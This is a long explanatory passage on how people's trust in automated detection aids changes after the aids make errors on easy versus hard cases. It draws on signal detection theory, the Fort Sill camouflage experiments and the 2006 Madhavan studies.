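# How Trust in Automated Detection Aids Falls After Errors on Easy Cases

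## Detection aids, their errors and the meaning of trust

An automated aid is software that examines the same material as a person and gives its own judgement, such as "target present". Navies use these aids to find mines in sonar images, and hospitals use them to find tumours in mammograms. No aid is always right, so the person using one has to decide, image by image, how much weight to give its output. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have run experiments on this decision for decades. One claim from this work is that people lose more trust in an aid when it fails on a case they find easy than when it fails on a hard one.

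An analyst searches aerial photographs using a detector that draws a box around anything it classes as a military vehicle. The detector misses a tank on open ground in daylight in one photograph, and a tank under camouflage netting in another. Both are the same kind of error. Should missing the tank on open ground lower the analyst's trust more than missing the one under the netting, and does it?

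Whether trust in a detection aid should fall after an error on an easy case is a separate question from whether it does. Experiments can answer the second question, and some published in 2006 suggest that trust does fall, though later ones do not all agree. The first question depends on what an obvious miss implies about the rest of the detector's output, and answering it requires defining some terms.

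### Four outcomes and two numbers

An image either contains a target or does not, and an aid either marks one or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. A hit is a target that the aid marks, and a miss is a target it does not mark. A false alarm is a mark where there is no target, and a correct rejection is an image without a target that the aid leaves unmarked. Reliability is the share of all cases that are hits or correct rejections.

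Reliability hides a good deal. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 adults from the Dalhousie University community in Canada, who took part for course credit and a small bonus, to look for mines in sonar images of the seabed. An aid helped them in some blocks of the experiment, at one of two settings. Each setting covered 100 images, half of them with a mine:

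| Setting of the aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 39 | 11 | 6 | 44 |
| More false alarms | 45 | 5 | 12 | 38 |

The aid is right on 83 images out of 100 at both settings. At the setting in the lower row, it finds six more mines and raises six more false alarms than at the setting in the upper row.

Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions in psychology, describes each row with two numbers, d′ and c. The theory assumes that every image gives the observer, human or machine, some evidence that a target is present. Images with a target give more evidence on average, but the amount varies among images of both kinds, so the two distributions overlap and no observer can separate them perfectly. The observer reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the decision criterion. Sensitivity,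 written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. It measures how well the observer separates targets from background, regardless of how readily they report a target. The measure c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive when the observer is reluctant to report targets and negative when they report them readily.

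Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Let H be the hit rate (hits divided by all images with a target) and F the false-alarm rate (false alarms divided by all images without one). Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

In the upper row, H is 39/50, or 0.78, and F is 6/50, or 0.12. The z values are 0.772 and −1.175, so d′ is 1.95 and c is +0.20. In the lower row, H is 0.90 and F is 0.24, with z values of 1.282 and −0.706, so d′ is 1.99 and c is −0.29. The lower row therefore describes in effect the same detector with a lower threshold.

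Percentage correct mixes sensitivity with the criterion, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, and so does the hit rate on its own. An observer with a d′ of 2 who sees as many targets as empty images scores 84% with the criterion at the midpoint between the two distributions, but only 74% if it shifts by one standard deviation in either direction. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America described radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, partly, it turned out, because they required different amounts of evidence. The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide. Where that assumption fails, d′ changes with the criterion, and the failure cannot be detected from a count of yes and no answers alone.

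The table also makes the aid's marks look more reliable than they would usually be in practice, because half its images contained a mine, whereas targets in real imagery are usually rare. If 10 images in 1,000 contained a mine, the more cautious setting in the table would produce about 8 hits and 119 false alarms, so about 94% of its marks would be wrong, even though d′ and c would be unchanged. The share of marks that are right is called the positive predictive value, and Knocton and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators followed an aid less as that share fell.

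### Trust, and what people do with it

In everyday speech, "she trusts the detector" can describe a feeling or a habit of following its output. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, separate the two. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output. In a sequence that Lee and See borrow from social psychology, beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. For example, an analyst may trust a detector but lack the time to switch it on, or distrust it but follow it anyway because there are four hundred images to clear before evening.

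The mine experiment shows why it is useful to measure both reported trust and behaviour. Knocton and colleagues told half their participants the aid's false-alarm rate and left the other half to work it out. The uninformed participants were readier to report a mine when the aid had the lower threshold, so their behaviour shifted with the aid's. Yet a trust questionnaire after each aided block found no significant difference between the two thresholds. A researcher using only the questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour.

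Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the aid's real performance. An analyst who expects a detector with 83% reliability to be right about five times in six is well calibrated. One who expects it to be right almost every time overtrusts it, and one who expects it to do little better than chance distrusts it. In practice, people often err towards distrust. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites studies in which people underestimated how reliable an imperfect aid was. Lee and See add the idea of functional specificity, which matters for the analyst with the two tanks. Trust is specific when it attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole system. By extension, an analyst might trust a detector over desert and doubt it over forest, and be right in both cases.

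Bad calibration leads to two kinds of bad reliance, usually called misuse and disuse, after Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on an aid when one should not, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a malfunctioning automated navigation system and let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when one should, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the threshold ignored how rare the real event was, as in the example of the 119 false alarms.

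These definitions use "should" in a fairly exact sense. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people should do the task by hand if their own sensitivity is higher than the aid's, and rely on the aid if its sensitivity is higher, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Most studies find that people work by hand more than this rule warrants, and person and aid together then often do worse than the aid would alone. The choice was less clear for participants in the mine experiment. By their second block without the aid, they were right on 84% of images, compared with 81% and 82% with it, so an aid that was 83% accurate could help them little.

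Automation bias is one route to misuse, in which people follow an aid's output instead of looking for themselves. An analyst may miss a tank because there is no box around it, or report a tank because there is a box, when a second look would have shown a barn. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of the experiments, also covers the related problem of complacency, which is poor monitoring of an aid by people whose other work competes for their attention. The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

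### Easy errors and hard errors

An easy error is an aid's error on a case that most people would judge correctly without help. A hard error is one on a case that many people would also get wrong. Both are defined by unaided human performance, not by how difficult the image was for the software or how much harm the error did. False alarms can also be easy or hard errors. For example, a box around an empty stretch of road is an easy error, while a box around a good decoy is a hard one.

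Researchers can measure how easy an image is by showing it to people who have no aid and recording how well they do. The Dutch research organisation TNO did this for military vehicles. *Image dataset for testing search and detection models* describes 44 colour photographs of natural scenes, each containing a single vehicle. It also describes the results of experiments with human observers on every image and the ground truth, which is independent knowledge of what was in the scene. Researchers can count how many observers find the target, time how long they take, or measure the target's conspicuity, which is how far from it an observer can look and still tell it apart from its surroundings.

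The difficulty of one case is different from the difficulty of a whole task. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposite effects of a harder task. People may rely on the aid more because they find the task hard, or rely on it less because they see it fail more often. An experiment that makes every image harder therefore changes several things at once, so it is weak evidence about how a single error on an easy case affects trust.

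To some extent, software and people find the same images hard. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment (2025)* tested YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast object detector, on photographs of Dutch dunes and of Amsterdam with a figure in camouflage clothing pasted in. The study compared the network's confidence that a person was present with how conspicuous human observers found the figure and how long they took to find it. The network and the observers agreed well overall but differed at close distances, where high-contrast patches that broke up the outline of the body had a particularly strong effect on the network. The study covers only one small network and one kind of target, but people probably have the least trouble at close range, so a mismatch there can lead to errors on images that people find easy.

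Two aids with the same reliability can therefore make their errors on quite different cases. For example, two detectors could both produce the upper row of the table on 100 aerial photographs, 50 of which contain a tank. Both would miss 11 tanks, but the first might miss only tanks under netting and the second only tanks on open ground. Their reliability, d′ and c would be identical, and a buyer could not tell from the counts which detector was which.

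Which tanks a detector misses makes a large difference to the analyst. Suppose an analyst working alone finds 95% of tanks on open ground and 40% of those under netting (invented but plausible figures). The analyst searches every photograph as carefully as if there were no detector, and reports any tank that either of them finds. With the first detector, which misses 11 tanks under netting, the analyst recovers four or five of them. With the second, which misses 11 on open ground, the analyst recovers ten or all 11. As long as the analyst keeps searching, the second detector is more useful, even though its mistakes are more embarrassing. An analyst with severe automation bias, who looks only where there is a box, misses the same 11 tanks as whichever detector is in use.

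The analyst will also learn of the two kinds of miss at very different rates. Anyone who looks can see that the detector has missed a tank on open ground, but a missed tank under netting may never come to light unless somebody on the ground reports it. Knocton and colleagues expect obvious errors, the ones a user detects, to undermine trust. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of how the brain responds to mistakes by automated agents, makes a similar point about tasks that people can do easily themselves, where an aid's errors stand out. If analysts in service turn against a detector after errors on easy images, that may be partly because those are the only errors they see. To find out whether an error on an easy image reduces trust more than one on a hard image, an experimenter has to know the ground truth for every image and tell participants about both kinds of error.

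## The Fort Sill photographs of camouflaged soldiers

The best-known experiments on trust in detection aids used photographs of Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma. Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at nearby Cameron University, began running them in the late 1990s with Hall Beck of Appalachian State University, Linda Pierce of the Army Research Laboratory and several others. The experimenters knew which photographs showed a camouflaged soldier, so they could count every error by a person or an aid.

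One military reason for the work was friendly fire. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) describes two systems that let a soldier send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target. If the signal comes back, the target is a friend. Such a system saves lives only if gunners rely on it when they should, and the Fort Sill photographs let researchers study this kind of reliance in a laboratory. Soldiers took part only as the targets in the photographs. The people looking for them were university students, though later summaries sometimes get this wrong.

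### The procedure

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the set-up that most of the experiments shared. Each student saw about 200 slides of Fort Sill terrain on a computer screen, each for about three quarters of a second. About half the slides showed a single soldier in some degree of camouflage, and the rest showed only terrain. Some soldiers were easy to find and others were not. After each slide, the student said whether a soldier had been there, with no time limit, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The experimenters told students that missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious errors.

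The experimenters described the aid, a "contrast detector", as a computer routine that rapidly scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. If it classed a soldier as probably present, "present" appeared with a red circle. Otherwise, "absent" appeared with a green circle. The circle did not show where in the picture the soldier might be, and the picture was gone by the time the student had to answer. Unlike an image analyst, who can zoom in on a suspicious patch and check it, the students had only a memory of a brief glimpse.

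### When the aid answered first

In one experiment, students saw the aid's answer before they gave their own. The experimenters assigned each student at random to an aid that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and told the students early on how reliable their aid was.

Dzindolet and colleagues then compared the students' error rates on slides where the aid was wrong and slides where it was right. The rate was .27 when the aid was wrong, which they took as a measure of misuse, and .13 when it was right, which they took as a measure of disuse. Whatever the aid's reliability, students were more likely to go along with a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The researchers concluded that students who saw the aid's answer first relied on it too much, which they attributed to automation bias.

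The gap between students' error rates of .27 on slides the aid got wrong and .13 on slides it got right may not show that the aid influenced them. If the aid happened to err on the slides with the best-hidden soldiers, the gap would have appeared even if students had ignored the aid. To test this, another group could judge the same slides without an aid, with error rates calculated separately for the slides the aid got wrong and those it got right. If that group's rates were also .27 and .13, the aid had no influence. If both were, say, .18, the aid's wrong answers raised students' error rate by nine percentage points and its right answers lowered it by five. Dzindolet and colleagues give no unaided rates for the two sets of slides in their account of the experiment. They do mention that students relied on the more reliable aids no more than on the less reliable ones, which is odd if the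 aid was causing the errors, and less odd if part of the gap came from the difficulty of the slides.

There is a further problem, which an unaided baseline would not fix. Good use of an aid also produces a gap of this kind. Take an observer with a d′ of 2, who is right on 84% of slides alone, and an aid that is right on 75% of slides, whether or not they contain a soldier. The observer's best policy is to require less evidence of a soldier after "present" and more after "absent". If r is the aid's reliability, the best shift of the criterion, in standard deviations, is

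ln[r / (1 − r)] / d′

which here is ln(3)/2, or 0.55. An observer who follows this policy errs on 33% of the slides that the aid gets wrong and 6% of those it gets right. Overall the observer is right on 87% of slides, which is better than either could manage alone. An observer who ignored the aid would err on 16% of both kinds of slide.

The students' .27 and .13 fall between these two cases and look more like the result of using the aid somewhat too little than too much. The comparison is rough because the students' unaided d′ is unknown and because Dzindolet and colleagues calculated error rates from the area under a curve, which only approximates the share of wrong answers. Still, an error rate twice as high when the aid is wrong as when it is right is not, on its own, evidence of over-reliance.

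An aid with 90% reliability is wrong on 20 of 200 slides and right on 180. If the two pooled rates held for students who used it, they would have made about 5 errors on the slides it got wrong and about 23 on the slides it got right, so most of their mistakes would have come from rejecting correct advice.

Later research on similar tasks fits this reading. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier evidence that people shift their criterion toward the aid's answer, but by less than they should. Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* starts from the same finding. They gave participants aids that were 93% reliable and compared the results with seven statistical models of how a person might combine their own judgement with an aid's.

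### When the aid answered second

In the other version of the experiment, students saw a slide, gave their answer and rated their confidence before the contrast detector's answer appeared. After all 200 slides, the experimenters told some of the students how many errors they and the aid had each made. Each student could then earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides, and had to choose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's. The students explained their choice in writing.

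Most of the students chose their own answers, including 81% of those whom the experimenters had told that the aid was far better than they were. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment by Moes and others, in which 67% of college students ignored their aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. These are much clearer cases of disuse than the .27 was of misuse, because the students knew the aid had the better record and still rejected it.

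Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two versions to the order of events, since people can use the aid's answer as a shortcut only if they see it before deciding. This is plausible, but the two versions also measured different things. One measured errors on each slide, and the other measured a single all-or-nothing choice at the end. The same student could be swayed by a red circle on one slide and still refuse to stake money on the aid an hour later. Isolating the effect of order would require using the same measure in both versions. Dzindolet and colleagues call the evidence indirect, since it comes from comparing separate studies with similar procedures.

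The stakes were also low. If a student had been right on 84% of slides and the aid on 92%, the case where the aid makes half as many errors, the student could expect to earn $4.20 over ten slides from their own answers and $4.60 from the aid's. Many people would give up 40 cents for the satisfaction of having earned the coupons themselves.

It is hard to say what soldiers would do with their lives at stake. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that disuse may be the bigger problem in combat, and mention interviews with Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned their automated systems off. In one passage, their theory implies that higher stakes make people put in more effort themselves and so neglect the aid. But elsewhere they predict that bigger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse among their students.

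### What a student could see of the aid's errors

Students who got no feedback had poor information about the aid and about themselves. In an invented example, 100 of the slides are easy and 100 are hard. A student errs on 2 of the easy slides and 30 of the hard ones, 32 in all. The aid errs on 8 of each, 16 in all, independently of the student. The student and the aid will then disagree on about 43 slides.

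A student who assumes they are always right will conclude that the aid made 43 errors, when it made 16. The student was wrong in about 29 of the 43 disagreements. A more modest student, who counts only disagreements on the easy slides, will notice about ten, and the aid was wrong in eight of those. Either way, the student sees many errors by the aid and almost none of their own.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute people's high opinion of their own performance to self-serving biases, the general tendency to exaggerate one's abilities and contributions. They may be right, but a lack of feedback is enough to explain the example. In their account, a person relies on an aid when its perceived reliability exceeds their own perceived reliability, so an error in either estimate can change the choice. In a 2000 experiment that fits both explanations, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce told students how much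 better the contrast detector was doing, after each slide, at the end, or both, and disuse fell. It did not disappear, as the 81% shows, so a lack of feedback cannot be the whole explanation.

### The reasons students wrote down

Students gave several kinds of written explanation for choosing themselves over the aid. The percentages do not add up to 100 because they come from different sets of students. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves.

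Another group had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did. Of these participants, 71% wrote that relying on it would not have earned them any more. They were right, so choosing to rely on themselves was not disuse. The remaining question is why so many chose themselves over an aid that was about as accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on oneself gives a sense of control, even when control makes no difference to the outcome.

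Many students also gave moral reasons, such as fairness. One wrote that earnings "should be based on how well I did or didn't do." The experimenters had told some students that their aid's answers came from the previous participant instead of a machine. Of these students, 24 (44%) gave such reasons, compared with 9 (17%) of those with the contrast detector.

Dzindolet and colleagues do not list obvious errors by the aid among the students' reasons. Some of the 23% who lacked trust may have been thinking of a slide where a soldier stood in plain view and the screen read "absent". Others may have had a vague sense that the aid was often wrong, or may never have trusted computers. The category covers all of these, so the students' explanations are not evidence that errors on easy slides put them off the aid.

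### Misjudging the aid, and knowing better

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes three kinds of error in deciding whether to use an automated aid. In a recognition error, a person doesn't realise that they can choose between the aid and doing the task by hand. In an appraisal error, they misjudge which of the two is better. In an action error, which later work calls an intent error, they know which is better but choose the other. Cornelius (2025), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, a thesis on simulated firing decisions, defines an intent error as knowingly choosing an option with a lower probability of success.

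The cafeteria offer ruled out recognition errors, because the experimenters put both options in front of the student. Before feedback, a student who chose their own answers may have made an appraisal error, like the student in the example who counted 43 mistakes. This was less likely once students knew the totals, though some may not have believed the figures. The students who wrote about fairness look like the clearest cases of intent error, because they thought the coupons should depend on their own work and did not claim to be better than the aid.

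Competition with the machine may also cause intent errors. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, they hypothesized that people become less willing to use automation the more they have personally invested in doing the task unaided.

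In an experiment on how errors affect the use of an aid, an analyst may stop using a detector after it misses a tank on open ground. The miss may have lowered the analyst's opinion of the detector, or the analyst may have already wanted to stop and used the miss as an excuse. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but a trust rating taken at the same time can help to tell them apart, and so can asking the analyst how many errors they expect the detector to make in the next hundred images.

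### The perfect automation schema

Before showing any slides, the Fort Sill experimenters told students that their aid, either the contrast detector or the previous participant, was not perfect, and asked how many errors it would make in the next 200 trials. On average, students expected 14.19 errors from the detector and 46.17 from the previous participant, or accuracy of about 93% and 77%.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, found that these high opinions did not carry over into use. Nearly 275 Cameron University students each took part in one of three experiments. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to disuse the automated aids. The paper explains this by a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines are nearly always right, which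 makes their errors stand out.

Students expected 14 errors in 200 from a machine and 46 from a person. An aid with 90% reliability makes 20, which could disappoint them if they think the aid is a machine and pleasantly surprise them if they think it is a person.

Disappointment alone cannot explain the result, though. If one student expects 14 errors from a machine, another expects 46 from a human, and each aid makes 20, both students should move their estimates towards 20. The first should still expect no more errors from the machine than the second expects from the human. Disappointment should therefore shrink the preference for the machine, not reverse it, but students ended up disusing the machine more than the human. So they must somehow have given more weight to errors by machines than to the same errors by people.

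People may notice and remember a machine's errors better because they do not expect them. Or they may think of a machine as either working or broken, and so take a single error as evidence that it is broken. That is reasonable for some machines, such as a pocket calculator, which does not get sums wrong when it works. It is a poor assumption about a detector, which has to set a threshold on evidence that overlaps between targets and non-targets, and so makes errors even when it works as designed.

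In their written reasons, some students cited fairness as a reason not to use an aid's answers. Fairness could also explain disuse in general, but not why students rejected the machine more often than the human. More of them cited fairness for the human aid than for the machine, so it should have made them reject the human aid more often.

The schema is also inferred from a mismatch between ratings and behaviour, and the students may not all have shared it. Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, treat it as varying from person to person. If they are right, the same blunder by the same detector could end one analyst's trust in it and barely change another's.

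### Trust after errors, and after an explanation

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) looked at trust more directly in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, which reports three further studies with Cameron students. The studies again used slides of Fort Sill, camouflaged soldiers and an automated decision aid. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

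The exception was when the experimenters explained why the aid might err. The explanation led students to trust the aid more and rely on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

An explanation could raise trust in two ways. It could help users predict which images the aid will get wrong. Someone who knows that a detector looks for contrast can guess that a man-shaped shadow might fool it, and can check shadowy slides more carefully. This trust is specific in Lee and See's sense, and it should improve decisions. An explanation could also make errors in general less shocking, so that users see them as quirks rather than signs that the machine is broken. That would restore trust whether the aid is good or bad, so the added trust would probably be unwarranted in some cases.

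The 2003 result is a problem for anyone who wants to repair trust in a detector by explaining its mistakes. An explanation may bring trust back to about the right level if the detector is good and its users have turned against it, but it may also lead users to trust a bad detector that they were right to distrust. Because trust can rise in both cases, a rise does not show which has happened. To find out, one has to compare users' trust with the detector's actual record, or check whether they now catch more of its errors.

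The trust ratings warrant some caution. Dzindolet and colleagues end by calling for valid and reliable self-report measures of trust in automation, so they evidently did not think the field had good ones yet. The finding about reliance does not depend on the ratings in the same way, since it concerns what students did.

### Easy and hard slides

None of these experiments, as Dzindolet and colleagues describe them, compared students who saw the aid fail on easy slides with students who saw it fail on hard ones. The slides varied in difficulty, which would have allowed such a comparison, but the experimenters instead manipulated the aid's reliability, the feedback, whether students believed the aid was a machine or a person, and whether they received an explanation of its errors.

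The results still bear indirectly on easy errors. Without feedback, a student notices mainly the aid's errors on easy slides, like the analyst who never hears about the tank under netting. So the students who turned against a reliable aid after seeing it err may have been reacting mostly to easy errors. But they would have reacted the same way if every error they learned about damaged trust equally, as a simple reading of the perfect automation schema implies.

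The 2000 experiment on feedback gives a small hint that an aid's errors on hard cases may do little to reduce trust in it. Feedback after every slide should have shown students more of the aid's errors, both hard and easy, yet it reduced disuse. But the students also learned about their own errors, which were more numerous, and that alone could have made the aid look better by comparison. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to choose which cases the aid gets wrong and keep everything else the same, as researchers did in experiments published in 2006.

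## The 2006 experiments comparing easy errors with hard errors

In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) compared an automated aid's errors on easy trials with its errors on difficult ones. Participants looked for targets with the aid's help, and the experimenters chose which kind of trial it would get wrong.

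In Study 1, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. In Study 2, the aid either missed targets or raised false alarms. It made these errors only on difficult trials for some participants, and on both difficult and easy trials for others.

In both studies, participants whose aid made easy errors trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, than those whose aid made only difficult errors. They also became readier to report a target, a downward shift in their decision criterion, and performed worse overall. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is better evidence that distrust spreads from easy cases to hard ones than of how much this harms performance.

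Disagreeing with the aid matters most on difficult trials, when people need its help. Overruling it on an easy trial does almost no harm, because they can see the answer for themselves. On difficult trials in Study 1, the aid that failed on easy trials gave better advice, yet people relied more on the other aid.

Some of that reliance may have been misuse. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes people who follow a poor aid because the task feels hard, even when they could do better alone, and repeats an earlier comparison of such an aid to a "concrete life preserver". If participants with the difficult-error aid misused it this way, the misuse still harmed them less than distrust harmed the others.

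### How distrust carries over

An invented example shows how this can happen. An analyst has 200 photographs to judge, 100 easy and 100 hard. The analyst gets every easy photograph right and can only guess at the hard ones, getting half of them right. Two detectors are available, and each makes 20 errors, so each is 90% reliable. The easy-error detector makes all its errors on easy photographs, and the hard-error detector makes all its errors on hard ones. The analyst always judges the easy photographs personally and has to decide whether to follow the detector on the hard ones.

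| | Easy-error detector | Hard-error detector |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 100 easy photographs | 20 | 0 |
| Errors on 100 hard photographs | 0 | 20 |
| Analyst's correct answers, following the detector on hard photographs | 200 | 180 |
| Analyst's correct answers, ignoring it on hard photographs | 150 | 150 |

The easy-error detector is the better one. But if nobody tells the analyst which answers were right, the analyst can check a detector only on the easy photographs, where the easy-error detector is wrong one time in five and the hard-error detector is always right. An analyst who uses these results to judge the detectors on the hard photographs will follow the hard-error detector and score 180, or ignore the easy-error detector and score 150.

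An analyst who follows some of the easy-error detector's advice can still do worse than with the hard-error detector. Following it on a share f of the hard photographs and guessing on the others gives 150 + 50f right answers. The hard-error detector would have given 180, so f has to be at least 0.6 to match it. An analyst who follows the easy-error detector on half of the hard photographs gets only 175 right.

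An analyst who rejects the easy-error detector on hard photographs must believe that it is much less accurate on them than on easy ones, as well as trusting it less in general. The analyst has seen it get 80% of easy photographs right. If they expected the same accuracy on hard photographs, they should still follow it there, because 80% is much better than guessing.

People have a reason to expect a detector to do worse on hard photographs than on easy ones, because they do worse themselves. The analyst's accuracy falls from 100% on easy photographs to 50% on hard ones. If a detector starts at 80% and its accuracy falls by a similar amount, its advice on the hard ones is close to worthless. Researchers use the term "human projection" for the assumption that machines find difficult what people find difficult. Under this assumption, a failure on an easy case is strong evidence that the detector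 will do poorly on hard ones.

Human projection, the assumption that an aid finds the same cases easy as people do, is false in Study 1 because the experimenters put the aid's misses on the easy trials. Outside the laboratory it is often partly true. The network that searched for camouflaged figures in the Dutch dunes agreed with human observers about most images, and a detector that missed a fifth of tanks in plain view but none under netting would be unusual. Madhavan and colleagues' participants may have applied a sensible expectation to a task where it did not hold. The result is therefore weaker evidence that people reason badly, but it is still good evidence of how they behave.

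The perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines are nearly always right, does not by itself explain why an easy error would hurt trust more than a difficult one. It therefore cannot replace human projection as the explanation here.

### Why the criterion fell

In the same illustration, distrust can also shift the analyst's decision criterion. Suppose 50 of the 100 hard photographs contain a tank, and the easy-error detector's errors were all misses. The analyst has never seen it raise a false alarm, so they accept every "present". But they have seen it answer "absent" when a tank was in plain view, so they report a tank anyway on half of the hard photographs it calls "absent".

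On the hard photographs, the analyst then has 50 hits, no misses and 25 false alarms. The criterion c cannot be calculated from a hit rate of exactly 1, so a common correction is to count half a miss when there are none. This gives a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, with z values of 2.33 and 0, so c is −1.16. If the analyst had followed the detector throughout, the same correction would have given rates of 0.99 and 0.01 and a c of zero. The analyst's distrust of the detector's "absent" responses has lowered the criterion.

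This account fits an aid that misses targets, but it fits false alarms poorly. An analyst who has seen a detector mark empty road should doubt its "present" and accept its "absent", which by the same arithmetic would raise the criterion c to +1.16. An analyst who doubted both answers equally would leave c at zero. Yet Madhavan and colleagues report that misses and false alarms had similar effects. The similarity may lie more in trust and agreement than in the criterion. If the criterion also fell after false alarms, something besides distrust of particular answers must have lowered it.

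Confidence is one possible factor. *Effects of Sensitivity, Criterion Shifts, and Subjective Confidence*, a paper by Madhavan and Gonzalez from the same year, cites the 2006 studies as evidence that people's confidence in their decisions shifts their bias and so affects their accuracy. Someone who stops listening to an aid has only their own judgement left, and their confidence in it could change how they decide doubtful cases.

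The experiment in that paper suggests, however, that low confidence raises the criterion. In it, 24 students at Carnegie Mellon University searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons without an aid. When they had to look for any of four weapons instead of one, their confidence fell and their criterion rose, so they became more reluctant to report a weapon. Remembering more weapons differs from getting bad advice from an aid, so this is only weak evidence. Still, it makes the aid's own misses seem the more likely cause of the falling criterion, at least in Study 1.

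### How many errors, and how many people noticed

In Study 2, some participants had an aid that made errors on difficult trials, and others had one that made errors on both difficult and easy trials. It is unclear from the abstract which of two possible designs Madhavan and colleagues used for this comparison.

Suppose that the difficult-error aid makes 20 errors, and the other group's aid makes the same 20 plus ten easy ones. Users should trust the second aid less because it is less reliable, so their lower trust would not show that easy errors reduce trust more than difficult ones. The disagreement on difficult trials would still need explaining, since both aids would have the same record there, but a general loss of trust after 50% more errors might explain it.

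The experimenter could instead replace ten of the difficult errors with easy ones, so that both aids make 20 errors. The number of errors could not then explain the lower trust. The aid with easy errors would also give better advice on difficult trials, as in Study 1, so participants who overruled it on those trials would be making a bigger mistake.

This worry applies less to Study 1, because each aid in that study failed on only one kind of trial. If the two aids missed the same number of targets, they were equally reliable, yet one still lost more trust. Because the two studies agree, we can be somewhat more confident in Study 2.

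Even when two aids make the same number of errors, people may not notice the same number. Without feedback, they may overlook difficult misses, such as tanks hidden under netting, so an aid with 20 easy misses would look much worse than one with 20 difficult misses. This could explain lower trust in the aid with easy misses even if people interpret easy and difficult errors the same way.

Researchers who cite the 2006 paper have often read it this way. *Learning From the Slips of Others* groups the finding with "automation surprise", an operator's startled reaction when a system such as an autopilot does something that doesn't match their understanding of it. In that paper's experiment, one measure of the brain's response to watching an agent make errors rose and fell with people's trust ratings. This links trust to how strongly an error registers, but an error could register strongly because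 it is easy to see or because it is hard to excuse.

If participants learn after every trial whether the aid was right, and their trust still falls further after easy errors than after hard ones, the effect cannot come from which errors they happened to notice. This feedback would also help participants learn that an aid that made easy errors was reliable on difficult trials, so a fair test would have to include trust ratings from early as well as late in the experiment.

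Whether a trial is easy or hard also depends on who the observers are. The 2006 design did not require its observers to be trained image analysts, and an experienced analyst would find more of the images easy than a student would. More of the same detector's errors would then fall on images the analyst finds easy, so it could lose more of the analyst's trust. But the analyst would also need its help on fewer images, so distrust would do less harm.

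### Misses and false alarms

The finding that misses and false alarms had similar effects is surprising, because research on alarms gives good reasons to expect a difference. False alarms reduce the share of alarms that are right, which should matter to users when an alarm sounds. Misses reduce the share of silences that are right, which should matter when the system is silent. Following work by Meyer, researchers call acting on an alarm compliance and acting on silence reliance. Because "reliance" usually has a broader meaning, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second.

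Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether each kind of error damages only the corresponding kind of behaviour. They had 32 students at the University of Illinois use a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while monitoring a gauge. The students had to do mental arithmetic to tell whether the gauge had left its safe range. Most of them had an aid that said "one" when it detected that the gauge was out of range.

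Each student completed 80 trials after practice, and half the trials contained a failure. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised a false alarm on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's aid never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and the experimenters told the students using them in advance which kind of error to expect.

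With the false-alarm aid, only 40 of 72 alarms were right, but silence was always right, so a student could safely ignore the gauge until an alarm sounded. With the miss-prone aid, every alarm was right, but 32 of 72 silences were missed failures, so the best strategy was to respond to alarms at once and watch the gauge the rest of the time.

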